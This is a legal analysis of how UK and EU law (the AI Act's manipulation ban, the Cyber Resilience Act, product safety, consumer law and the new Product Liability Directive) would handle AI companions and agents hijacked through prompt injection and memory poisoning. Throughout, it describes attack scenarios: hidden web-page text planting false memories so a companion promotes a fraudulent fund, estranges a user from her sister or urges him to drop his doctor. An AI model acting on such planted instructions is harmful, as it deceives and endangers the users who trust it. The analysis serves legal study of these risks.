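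The Online Safety Act 2023 applies regardless of device and mainly covers search engines and services on which users encounter each other's content. In November 2024 the regulator, Ofcom, explained that these categories include some chatbots, such as chatbots that users create and share with others, and tools that search several websites. A companion chatbot that talks only to its own user and doesn't search the web was generally outside the Act as originally passed, unless it produced pornography. Searching the web, which exposes an agent to prompt injection, may also bring it under the Act.

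In February 2026 the government said it would make all chatbots subject to the Act's duties on illegal content. These duties suit some hijackings better than others. Fraud is a priority offence under the Act, so a provider would probably have to consider the risk that its companion would promote a fraudulent fund. But if an attacker makes the companion turn a user against her sister, what it tells her may not be illegal.

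The Act can also apply when a hijacked agent posts on a social network. If an attacker makes a cook's agent advertise a fraudulent investment to her followers, the network must deal with the post much as it would if the cook had written it. That duty falls on the network, so it gives the vendor no direct reason to make the agent more secure.

### Compensation under the Consumer Protection Act

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets people claim compensation from the producer of a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect. The claimant must show that the defect caused death, personal injury or damage to private property, and can't recover property losses of £275 or less.

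Personal injury includes harm to a person's mental condition, so a user might have a claim if a hijacked toy or companion caused a psychiatric illness. A man who moves his pension into a fraudulent fund has no claim under the Act, because he has suffered pure economic loss, meaning a loss of money without any injury or property damage.

It is also doubtful whether the Act covers software by itself. It defines a product as "any goods or electricity", including components. A talking toy is plainly goods, and bad software inside it can make the toy defective. A downloaded app is harder to fit within the definition. In *St Albans v ICL*, a 1996 case about a council's faulty computer program, a Court of Appeal judge said that a disk containing a program was goods but the program itself was not. The remark wasn't necessary to the decision and concerned different legislation. Still, Parliament mentioned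 electricity separately, which suggests that it didn't expect "goods" to include intangible things automatically.

The opposing argument is that the 1987 Act exists to protect people from unsafe products, and that a program is no safer when downloaded than when bought on a disk. No appellate court has settled whether the Act covers an app. The EU's new Product Liability Directive avoids the problem by naming software as a product. For a British toy with a cloud model, it is also unclear whether the model is part of the toy or a separate service.

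Even the owner of a hijacked toy would have to show that it was defective. The maker could point out that the toy's memory was clean when it left the factory, but the owner could reply that the weakness the attacker used was already there. The maker would also struggle to use the Act's defence for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, since researchers have discussed prompt injection for years. The maker's better argument is that people aren't entitled to expect perfect security from a product that nobody can fully secure. The owner would therefore do better to identify a specific weakness that the maker could have removed, such as letting any web page change the toy's memory.

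In 2025 the Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, announced a review of product liability that considers whether the 1987 Act suits digital products and AI. Its proposals won't bind courts unless Parliament adopts them, so for now courts must apply the Act's definition of a product as "goods or electricity". Someone who paid for a companion app may also have a claim in contract, because the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires paid-for digital content to be of satisfactory quality. Many companion apps have free versions, though, and even a paying user would have to prove that the vendor's breach caused the loss.

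### Negligence when an attacker did the harm

To succeed in negligence, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused a loss that the law compensates. The duty is hard to establish when someone hijacks an agent, because courts don't usually hold one party liable for failing to stop another from deliberately causing harm. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals started a fire in an empty cinema, and it spread to nearby buildings. The House of Lords held that the owner wasn't liable, partly because it didn't know that vandals had been getting in.

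The Supreme Court explained the exceptions in *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* in 2024. A defendant can have a duty to protect someone if they have taken on responsibility for protecting that person, have special control over the source of the danger, have stopped somebody else from helping, or have a position that carries such a duty.

The user of a hijacked companion could argue that the vendor had special control. The vendor decides what can enter the companion's memory, and the attacker reaches the user through the vendor's product. The vendor is therefore more closely connected to the attacker than the cinema owner was to the vandals. If the vendor advertised the companion as safe to confide in, the user could also argue that the vendor had taken on responsibility for protecting her.

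An earlier hacking case, *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), is less encouraging. A customer sued a retailer after attackers stole customers' data from its systems. The High Court rejected the negligence claim because data protection law already imposed duties on the retailer and the customer's distress wasn't a loss that negligence law compensates. A companion user with a psychiatric illness would have a stronger case on the second point. She could also argue that data protection law doesn't deal with everything a hijacked companion might tell her.

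Financial losses are also hard to recover, because negligence law usually compensates pure economic loss only if the defendant took on responsibility for the advice or service. A bank that invites customers to discuss their pensions with its assistant may well have done so. That is harder to argue of a vendor that offers a free companion app and clearly warns users not to rely on it for financial decisions.

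A user who established a duty would still have to show that the vendor's precautions were unreasonable. A successful attack wouldn't prove this, since even a careful vendor can't prevent every prompt injection. But a vendor that ignored a published, fixable weakness, such as the memory-planting links that Microsoft found, would find its precautions much harder to defend. A court could also look at the AI Code and the ETSI standard to see what a careful vendor does. Neither would bind the court, but a vendor that had given its agent unnecessary permissions and told nobody about the risk would have to explain why it ignored both documents.

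## European rules against manipulation and unsafe products

In the pension fraud described earlier, the CRA requires the Irish vendor to report the attack and, from December 2027, to secure its companion app. Other EU laws deal more directly with what happened to the users. The AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems, product safety law requires consumer products to be safe, and consumer law forbids traders from misleading their customers. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly to govern a company's own conduct, so they are harder to apply when someone outside the company manipulated the users.

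### The ban on manipulative AI systems

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers AI systems of every risk class, including free open-source agents. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which is more than twice the CRA's. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) split the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

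1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially. This means appreciably impairing their ability to decide in an informed way, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

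The pension fraud seems to meet the last three. Presenting false information that deceives people counts as a deceptive technique, and the companion told its users that a fraudulent fund was a good investment. No human has to intend the deception. The Commission gives the example of a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data.

However, a false statement is not always a deceptive technique. The European Commission accepts that a chatbot which invents facts may fall outside the ban if its vendor has explained its limits, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive fields such as health. A planted falsehood is different because someone meant it to deceive, but a vendor that took these precautions would probably ask for the same leniency.

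On the third condition, regulators normally consider how an average member of the affected group would react. They can consider a particular person instead if the manipulation was highly personalised, as an AI companion's often would be. They don't have to wait until someone acts on the manipulation, for example by transferring a pension, and they can rely on scientific evidence about how people are likely to behave.

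Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the Commission's examples include a chatbot that offers fraudulent products. Regulators should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A lost pension would almost certainly qualify, but a bogus €40 warranty from a furniture shop's assistant probably wouldn't unless very many customers bought it. The companion that turned a user against her sister is harder to judge. Psychological harm can build up unnoticed, but a regulator would need evidence that the quarrel had seriously affected her mental health or well-being.

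Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, again only if significant harm is likely. This ban would fit better if the attacker had aimed the pension scheme at confused elderly users.

### When an outsider supplies the manipulation

The vendor can point out that the app it placed on the market manipulated nobody, and that a criminal changed it later. The guidelines partly support this argument. They instruct regulators to interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are high, and to disregard harm from external factors that a vendor could neither control nor reasonably foresee.

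The European Commission's example of an external factor is a user who becomes depressed because of events in their private life, whereas prompt injection is a well-known attack on the product itself. The Commission also says vendors must not supply systems that are reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way. Vendors should take feasible and proportionate measures against foreseeable misuse, and keep checking that their systems comply after release.

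On this view, whether a vendor is in breach depends largely on its precautions. If the vendor still let any web page write to the companion's memory, a regulator could argue that the manipulation was a likely result of the design. A vendor that had closed this route and then suffered a new kind of attack would probably not be in breach. By the same reasoning, a shop that deploys an assistant with reasonable care should not be in breach either.

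A recent amendment weakens the argument against the vendor, because it adds a rule on missing safeguards for other harms but not for manipulation. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Under the new Article 5(1a), a vendor can breach these bans by failing to provide reasonable safeguards, but only if the prohibited output is a foreseeable and reproducible result of the system.

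A vendor could therefore argue that Article 5(1)(a) does not punish missing safeguards. A regulator could reply that the new paragraph merely spells out for two bans the approach the Commission had already taken to all the bans. That reply is reasonable, but the Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and the narrow reading favours the vendor. A fine seems realistic only if a vendor plainly neglected a known weakness.

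### Does the attacker "use" the agent?

The AI Act doesn't define "use". In its guidelines, the European Commission interprets the term to include any misuse, foreseeable or not. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, but the Commission never treats criminal activity as purely personal. A fraudster who hijacks an AI companion to sell a fake fund might therefore seem to be using it in a prohibited way.

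However, the guidelines apply the ban to providers and deployers. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, which the Commission takes to mean assuming responsibility for the decision to deploy it and for how it operates. A hijacker assumes no such responsibility. Someone who hides a sentence in a web page may not know which agents will read it, so it is hard to call that person a deployer. The argument that an attacker is a deployer is stronger if the attacker steals an agent's access token and runs the account directly, as anyone could have done on Moltbook.

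The answer makes little practical difference for criminals, because fraud is already a crime and the hard part is finding the culprit. It could matter more for the 31 companies that Microsoft caught trying to plant recommendations in assistants' memories, because a regulator could identify and fine them. But the regulator would have to show that significant harm was likely. A recommendation to trust a particular software company will rarely cause such harm, though the health and finance companies would be more exposed to enforcement.

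### Why most companions and assistants are not high-risk

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist malicious outsiders' attempts to alter their use or performance, which matches the problem of a hijacked agent quite closely. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent can meet this duty only if its vendor enforces limits outside the model. For example, giving a model read-only access to an inbox makes it impossible for the model to delete emails, whereas instructing it not to delete them is not a security control.

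Few companions have to comply with Article 15, however. An AI system can be high-risk in two ways:

- It is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws, or is itself such a product, and those laws require an outside assessment.
- Its intended purpose is on a list in Annex III, which covers areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit, law enforcement, migration and justice.

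The amount of influence an agent has over its user is not a criterion for classing it as high-risk. Nannini and colleagues note that an agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one that summarises meetings using the same technology usually has only disclosure duties. They say the same is usually true of customer service agents and personal assistants, unless the agent takes part in something like a credit decision. Annex III includes systems intended to influence how people vote, but only the vendor's intention counts, so a companion wouldn't become high-risk because a hijacker used it to sway an election.

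Some companions may still qualify as high-risk because Annex III includes emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a voice or a face. A companion that detects sadness in its user's voice could therefore be high-risk, while one that detects it in typed messages would not. This is an odd result if the companion is hijacked, since the attacker could exploit the sadness either way.

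A talking toy might qualify as a regulated product, but the Omnibus has made this less likely. AI that only assists users or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The maker would argue that the chatbot is for fun, while a parent could argue that a hijacked toy might tell a child to climb out of a window. Even if the parent were right, the toy would be high-risk only if toy law also required an outside assessment for health and safety reasons.

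### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. It did not affect the ban on manipulation. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the law firm Cobalt, give some of the other dates.

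| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, including the one on manipulative systems |
| 2 August 2026 | The disclosure duties in Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | The new bans on sexual material; machine-readable marking of AI content by systems released before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the purposes listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

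A high-risk system already on the market when the duties for such systems begin is generally exempt from them until its vendor significantly changes the design. The exemption also covers new units of the same model, so a vendor could keep selling an unchanged system without meeting Article 15.

The Omnibus also changed who enforces the Act. If one company supplies both the model and the agent, the European Commission's AI Office normally supervises the agent. If a companion's vendor rents its model from an unrelated company, a national authority usually remains responsible. A victim can complain to the regulator in either case.

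### How CRA compliance can satisfy Article 15

A recruitment agent sold as downloadable software would fall under both Article 15 of the AI Act and the CRA. Under Article 12 of the CRA, if the agent meets the CRA's essential requirements, regulators must treat it as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the vendor's CRA declaration covers them. The Omnibus repeats this rule in the AI Act without changing its effect. Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements still apply separately.

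Nannini and colleagues found that the general CRA standards did not address prompt injection, and that their drafters did not formally coordinate with the committee writing the AI Act's cybersecurity standard. A vendor might therefore use the shortcut to claim that it satisfies Article 15 after following standards that include no test for the attack most likely to succeed. That claim would be open to challenge, because Article 12 applies only if the product meets the CRA's requirements themselves.

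Article 12 does nothing for an ordinary companion app, which has no Article 15 duties to satisfy.

### Disclosure and the most powerful models

Article 50 applies to companions and assistants whatever their risk class. Vendors must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, and must mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Deployers must label deepfakes.

A hijacked companion can comply with all of this. Its user already knows that it is an AI system, and Article 50 doesn't require anyone to tell her that a criminal has changed its memory. Disclosure may do more for people who never chose to use the agent. Nannini and colleagues argue that the duty to disclose extends to people affected by an agent's actions, such as the recipients of its emails. A cook's followers might be more sceptical of a diabetes cure promoted by her hijacked agent if they knew that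 software was writing her posts.

The AI Act also regulates the models that agents run on. Suppliers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, test them against attacks, protect them and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The category covers models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations and others that the Commission designates. When designating a model, the Commission can consider its autonomy and tool use. The Omnibus did not postpone these duties, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

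Better testing of a leading model could make every agent built on it harder to hijack. But the model's supplier does not control how a companion's vendor stores memories or which web pages can change them. A vendor that runs a small open model may not benefit from these duties.

### General product safety and the dispute over software

The General Product Safety Regulation has applied since 13 December 2024 and requires consumer products to be safe. It mainly fills gaps left by more specific laws. Article 6 lists what to consider when judging safety, including the security features a product needs to protect it from malicious third parties who could make it dangerous. The recitals also mention the risk that connected products pose to mental health, particularly children's.

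These provisions would apply well to a successor to the Cayla doll. If a stranger used the toy to terrify a child, the security weakness and the psychological harm would both be relevant to whether the toy was safe. In a recall, the business responsible must normally let consumers choose between at least two of repair, replacement and refund, which would have helped the German parents who had to destroy their dolls. The Regulation protects health and safety but not savings, so it would be much harder to apply to a smart speaker that recommended a fraudulent fund.

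It is disputed whether the Regulation covers software sold without a device. It defines a product as an "item" and doesn't mention standalone software. Nannini and colleagues conclude that agents without a physical product probably fall outside it. They point out that lawmakers expressly included software in the new Product Liability Directive at about the same time, and that the Commission had earlier recommended including it in product safety law.

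There is a case for the wider reading, in which an "item" need not be tangible. The CRA covers apps, and its recitals name the General Product Safety Regulation as the fallback for other safety risks, which would be strange if that Regulation could never apply to an app. But the CRA also covers many physical devices, for which the fallback makes sense, and the contrast with the Product Liability Directive is hard to explain under the wider reading. A regulator that tried to recall a companion app under the General Product Safety Regulation would probably be challenged in court.

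### The gap before sale

Most importantly, Nannini and colleagues find a gap in the rules for agents that are neither high-risk nor part of a physical product. The CRA can require the vendor to make such an agent secure, but they find no law applying before sale that requires the agent not to harm people through its normal operation or foreseeable misuse. They wrote in April 2026, and the final Omnibus did not fill the gap.

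The finding is right about safety duties, although Article 5 qualifies it by banning the worst manipulation. The ban applies to any AI system before it is sold, and the AI Office has called it "particularly relevant" to agents. But it doesn't require a vendor to find out how its AI companion talks to a suicidal user, and nobody has to check the companion before its launch.

The gap is also narrower for a hijacked app than for one that is harmful by design, because the CRA requires an app's vendor to consider how an attack could affect users' health and safety. This duty does not normally cover a companion available only on a website. Consumer and platform law might still apply, but those laws mostly control how businesses behave and do not require a safety assessment before launch.

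The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices that could cause an average consumer to make a transaction they would not otherwise have made. It does not require significant harm, so a €40 warranty is enough, and a trader can breach it unintentionally. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), a travel agency advertised exclusive rights to certain hotel rooms, but the hotels had also promised rooms to a competitor. The Court of Justice held that a misleading practice can be unfair even if the trader took proper care. A furniture shop whose hijacked assistant recommends a bogus warranty is in a similar position, although it could argue that a stranger's words are not its own commercial practice. If that argument fails, the Directive entitles the customers to remedies including compensation. The Directive is less useful against the companion's vendor, who was not selling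 the pension fund, and it does not cover a family quarrel that involves no transaction.

The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from deceiving or manipulating users through the design or operation of their interfaces. A recital includes practices that distort users' choices "in effect", so the platform need not intend the manipulation. But a hijacked agent's post is content on the platform, not part of its interface, and a companion that talks privately to one user is not normally a platform at all. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce systemic risks, taking into account deliberate manipulation of their services by outsiders. The European Union made these assessments the starting point for examining AI systems built into such services. The operator of such a social network would therefore have to consider what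 hijackers could do with its built-in assistant.

### Between the break-in and the intention

Manipulation rules focus on the company that supplies or uses a system, while security rules depend on whether someone has interfered with it. A company can sometimes breach manipulation rules without intending to, but a regulator then usually has to connect the manipulation to something the company did or failed to do. A hijacked agent can therefore be covered by neither kind of rule.

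Suppose a start-up with 20 employees runs an AI companion on a website and has taken sensible precautions against prompt injection. A user asks the companion to summarise a web page about a new diet. Hidden text on the page makes it persuade him to stop seeing his doctor, and he becomes seriously ill. There was no break-in in the usual sense, because he gave the companion the page, and the CRA does not cover the website anyway. The start-up probably hasn't breached Article 5, because it did not intend the manipulation or neglect an obvious weakness. Product safety law doesn't apply because no device is involved, nor does consumer law, since the manipulation didn't lead to a purchase. The person who hid the text intended the manipulation, but is probably not a deployer under the AI Act and may be impossible to find.

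## Compensation under European product liability law

The man who stopped seeing his doctor on a hijacked companion's advice may have no regulator to turn to, but he may have a claim for compensation. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (PLD), a manufacturer must pay for certain kinds of harm that a defective product causes, however careful the manufacturer was. He has to prove that the companion was defective, that he suffered a kind of damage the Directive recognises, and that the defect caused it. He doesn't have to prove that anyone broke into the companion or intended to manipulate him.

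### Which products and people the Directive covers

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) includes software in its definition of a product. Recital 13 mentions AI systems and applies the rule whether the software runs on the user's device, in the cloud or as a service. A companion that exists only on a website is therefore a product under the PLD, although it normally falls outside the CRA.

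A cloud model can also count as a component of the app or talking toy that depends on it. A toy's maker can be liable for a rented model if the maker agreed to the connection, even though the CRA would normally exclude that model. Like the CRA, the PLD covers only products supplied commercially, but this includes free products. Someone who shares an open-source agent as a hobby has no liability under the PLD, while a company that builds the same agent into a commercial product is liable for the agent's defects.

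A vendor might object that its software worked and only the advice was bad. Under Recital 13, information such as e-books and media files is not a product. The Court of Justice took a similar view of the old law in *Krone* (2021). A reader had a toxic skin reaction after following advice in a newspaper column to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, but the Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product.

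A companion differs from a newspaper because it is software, which recital 13 describes as capable of causing damage "through its execution". The complaint about a hijacked companion is also that a stranger could take control of it, and that this weakness led to harm through bad advice. The vendor's objection would be stronger if the companion had got a medical fact wrong without being hijacked.

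The PLD applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the 1985 directive covers only products from before that day, so a product launched on 9 December would have fallen under neither directive. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, and lawyers disputed whether it covered software, as Januschewsky explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

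Under recital 40, a substantially modified product counts as newly available from the time of the modification, and an AI system's continuous learning can have the same effect. An update that let a companion released in 2025 browse the web and remember what it read might therefore bring the companion under the PLD. The Directive doesn't settle whether an unchanged 2025 version downloaded in 2027 is an old product or a new one.

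Any natural person who suffers damage can claim, including people who never used the product. If a follower believed the cook's hijacked agent about the diabetes cure, stopped taking insulin and ended up in hospital, she could claim against the agent's vendor. An insurer that had paid her hospital bill and taken over her rights could also claim. Companies can't claim for their own losses.

### What makes an agent defective

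Under Article 7, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider what the public at large is entitled to expect, not what a particular buyer expected. They also consider the product's intended users, so an AI companion for recently bereaved people would have to be safer than an assistant that finds recipes.

Security is part of this test, because Article 7 requires courts to consider "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements", and recital 32 confirms that a vulnerability can make a product defective. Once the CRA's main duties begin in December 2027, it will be much easier to show that a companion app is defective if it lacks a required protection. Users of website companions will usually have no such requirement to cite and will have to argue from what people may expect.

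Courts must also consider how a product's ability to learn or acquire new features affects its safety. According to recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This fits memory poisoning well because the vendor chose to build a companion whose behaviour depends on what it stores. The vendor can therefore hardly argue that the product was not defective and that an outsider merely added a false memory to it.

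A vendor can't avoid liability with a disclaimer. Under Recital 31, a warning isn't enough to make an otherwise defective product safe, and Article 15 prevents manufacturers from excluding their liability by contract. An update that fixes a flaw doesn't by itself prove that the previous version was defective. A recall counts as evidence of a defect but doesn't create a presumption of one.

### A weakness that every rival shares

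Nobody can yet sell an agent that is immune to prompt injection. A vendor could argue that people are entitled to expect only the safety that somebody knows how to provide. A kitchen knife, for example, isn't defective just because its manufacturer can't prevent it from cutting people. The vendor would also say that if all agents are open to the same attack, its own agent is as safe as a buyer could reasonably expect.

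The user could reply that the standard in Article 7 is what people may expect, not what the industry delivers. If common practice set the standard, a whole industry could lower it by neglecting the same precaution. Before the Mirai botnet, many makers shipped cameras and routers with default passwords, and the practice was unsafe even though it was common. The knife is also a poor comparison because its danger is obvious, whereas someone who asks a companion to summarise a web page cannot see that the page contains instructions to the companion.

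The consequences would also be milder than under a strict reading of the CRA. A court could find all of these agents defective without forbidding any of them, because a defective product can stay on sale if its vendor pays for the injuries it causes. Recital 2 describes liability without fault as a way of fairly sharing the risks of modern technology, and such a system is arguably meant for risks that no one can remove.

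Courts will probably be more cautious and, as with the British toy, look for a particular weakness that the vendor could have removed. A companion would be much harder to call defective if it asks its user before saving anything and limits what a stranger's text can do, even if it is compromised by an unusual attack. This approach brings back some of the argument about whether the vendor was careful, which the PLD was meant to avoid, but it gives judges a workable way to decide which agents are defective.

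The vendor might also rely on the state-of-the-art defence in Article 11, which exempts a manufacturer from liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The defence does not cover a known defect that nobody could fix. Because prompt injection is already well known, a vendor could try the defence only for a wholly new technique, and the user would answer that the technique exploited the same known weakness.

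### Updates and attackers after the sale

A manufacturer normally escapes liability if it proves that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. This defence would help the vendor of a companion with a poisoned memory, but Article 11(2) largely removes it. The manufacturer remains liable if the later defect comes from software or a connected digital service within its control, or from a lack of updates needed for safety. Control includes merely being able to supply updates.

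Suppose researchers publish a new way of poisoning AI companions' memories in March, and the vendor develops a defence but postpones its release until the summer. If an attacker uses the method in May, the vendor can't escape liability by showing that the app was safe when it was sold in January. The result would be different if the vendor had released the update in April and the user had refused to install it.

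The duty to supply updates comes from the CRA, not the PLD. But no PLD provision ends liability for missing updates when the CRA's support period ends. A vendor that had clearly announced the end of support would argue that people were no longer entitled to expect updates. Under the PLD, victims generally have three years to sue from when they learned, or could have learned, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. This helps people who discover a manipulation late, although the right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market.

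Under Article 13 of the PLD, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. A vendor therefore cannot escape liability by arguing that a criminal did the harm, which is its most natural defence and often a good one in English negligence law. The vendor must compensate the victim in full and can then try to recover the money from the attacker, if the attacker can be found.

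A victim can rely on Article 13 only after proving a defect, and a successful attack doesn't prove one. A court may also reduce or refuse compensation if the victim's own carelessness contributed to the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of someone who negligently fails to install updates. A vendor might likewise call a user careless for sending money despite a warning from her bank, but it would then be blaming her for trusting a product it sold as trustworthy.

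### Which harms count

Article 6 contains a closed list of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised harm to psychological health
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work
- the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes

Psychological harm is the most important type of damage for a hijacked companion. Recital 21 refers to harm that is medically recognised and certified, affects the victim's general state of health and could require therapy or treatment. Diagnosed depression would qualify, but shame, anger and sleepless nights would not unless they amounted to an illness. The user whose companion turned her against her sister would have no claim for the quarrel itself, but might have one if it made her ill.

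The item on data looks relevant to memory poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts what the companion has stored about its user. But if the user can recover the correct data at no cost, she may have suffered no material loss, so claims under this item would rarely bring much compensation.

Recital 24 states that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. This applies whether the agent persuades its user to pay a fraudster or makes the payment itself. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries but not for lost money. It also reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details would bear the losses.

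Harm to public debate fits the list of compensable damage even less well. If hijacked agents flooded a social network with false claims about an election, millions of people might be worse informed, but none would have an injury, damaged property or corrupted data to show a court. The follower who gave up insulin can claim because she herself was physically harmed.

### An example: €20,000 and a depression

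Suppose a retired teacher uses a companion app that she downloaded in 2027. An attacker's web page plants a false memory in the app, and for three weeks the companion recommends an investment that doesn't exist. She sends €20,000 to the attacker. When she discovers the fraud, she develops depression, which a psychiatrist diagnoses. Her treatment costs €6,000.

| Loss | Can she recover it under the PLD? | What else might help |
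|---|---|---|
| €20,000 sent to the fraudster | No, because it is pure economic loss | Contract, fault-based liability, data protection law or a claim against the fraudster |
| €6,000 for treatment | Yes, if she proves the defect and the causal link | Other routes may also be open |
| Earnings lost through the illness | Yes, on the same conditions | As for treatment |
| Pain and suffering from the depression | Only as far as national law compensates it | National rules on injury |
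| Distress before she became ill | No | Data protection law, in some cases |

Leaving aside any award for suffering, she would recover at most €6,000 of the €26,000, or about 23%. If the court found her a quarter to blame for ignoring her bank's warning, it could reduce the €6,000 to €4,500.

The Directive compensates for damaged or destroyed property. Even if her stolen savings count as property, they were transferred to someone else's account, not damaged or destroyed. Recital 24 also excludes pure economic loss, so it would be strange for courts to compensate that loss as damage to property.

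The order of events also matters. Article 6 covers all material losses that result from an injury, but she lost the €20,000 before she became depressed, so the loss did not result from the depression. If the hijacked companion had first caused a diagnosed illness, and the illness had led her to give her savings away, she could plausibly claim the savings as well.

The vendor would probably contest even the €6,000 claim. It could argue that the depression came from losing money, a kind of loss the Directive deliberately excludes. The teacher could respond that Article 6 covers psychological injury whether or not a financial loss led to it. The text supports her, but the Directive doesn't define causation, so national courts will decide how indirect the causal link can be.

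She needs another law to recover the €20,000, and the PLD leaves most other laws available to her. She may have a contract claim if the companion's security was worse than the vendor had promised. French law has no general rule against compensating pure economic loss caused by fault. German law normally compensates it outside contract only in narrower cases, such as intentional harm or the breach of a statute meant to protect the victim. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes as unsettled whether people can still use German fault-based liability alongside the PLD.

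Data protection law is a less obvious possibility. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to compensation for financial and non-financial damage caused by a breach of its rules, which require adequate security for personal data. If the vendor's poor security let a stranger alter what the companion stored about her, she could claim the €20,000 as damage caused by that breach. The vendor would reply that her own decision to send the money caused the loss, not the altered data.

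### Proving the defect and the decision

The teacher has her own chat history, while the vendor has the memory records, the standing instructions and the results of its security tests. Under Article 9, she can ask the court to order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible. A diagnosis and screenshots of the companion recommending a non-existent investment would probably suffice. The vendor may have to compile new documents from its records, and the court can require it to present them in a form she can understand.

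The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. The vendor can also ask for evidence it needs for its defence, which might include months of intimate conversations with the companion, or messages in which the teacher told a friend that she had wanted to invest anyway. Some victims may prefer to drop the case rather than disclose such material.

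Under the PLD, courts must also presume a defect if the vendor fails to disclose relevant evidence, if an obvious malfunction caused the damage, or if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. Recital 46 gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use as an obvious malfunction. When a hijacked companion chats as pleasantly as ever, the malfunction is far from obvious.

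The presumption for a broken safety requirement may be more useful, but whether it applies depends on the disputed purpose of the CRA. The teacher gets the presumption if the CRA's security requirements protect users' health as well as systems and data. If they protect only systems and data, the presumption doesn't apply, because the requirements weren't intended to prevent depression. This dispute seemed academic when a regulator was deciding how to classify an incident, but it could decide who wins a damages claim.

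For complex products, the court must also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but, despite disclosure, faces excessive difficulties in proving it. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and says that a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions.

This should help the teacher show that the attacker's web page changed what the companion told her. It is less clear that it helps her show that the companion's words made her send the money, because that depends on her state of mind, which the vendor knows no more about than she does. Article 10 mentions technical and scientific complexity "in particular", so other difficulties may also count, but a court could reasonably decide that the difficulty of proving why she sent the money is just the ordinary uncertainty of any case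 about advice.

Another presumption covers causation where the damage is typical of the defect. Recital 47 bases this presumption mainly on similar cases, and there are hardly any yet. Most people would also not call depression a typical result of a faulty memory filter. The teacher might do better to describe the defect as one that lets criminals deceive vulnerable users, because illness is a less surprising result of fraud.

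Experiments on persuasion help her only to a limited extent. In the bookshop experiment, 40.7% of participants chose a sponsored book when the chatbot covertly promoted them, compared with 22.4% of those who used a search page. If the chatbot put nobody off the sponsored books, it caused about 18 in every 41 of those choices, or roughly 45%. A judge who had only these figures, and asked whether the chatbot was more likely than not the cause, would reject all 41 claims, even though about 18 of the claimants would be right that the chatbot caused their choice.

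The teacher's position is better than theirs because the investment existed only as part of the attacker's scheme. A shopper might have picked the sponsored book anyway, but the teacher is unlikely to have chosen this fund without hearing about it from the companion or the page. If her chat history shows that she first heard of it there, asked whether it was safe and paid an hour later, most judges would probably accept the causal link. It would be far harder to prove that a hijacked companion had steered someone towards a genuine but badly performing pension fund that banks were also advertising.

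### Which countries have the new law

Member states must write the PLD into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will be late. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found, less than four months before the deadline, that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known progress. Germany has since finished too, passing a new product liability act on 8 October and publishing it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. As of 4 December, Austria had only a ministry's draft.

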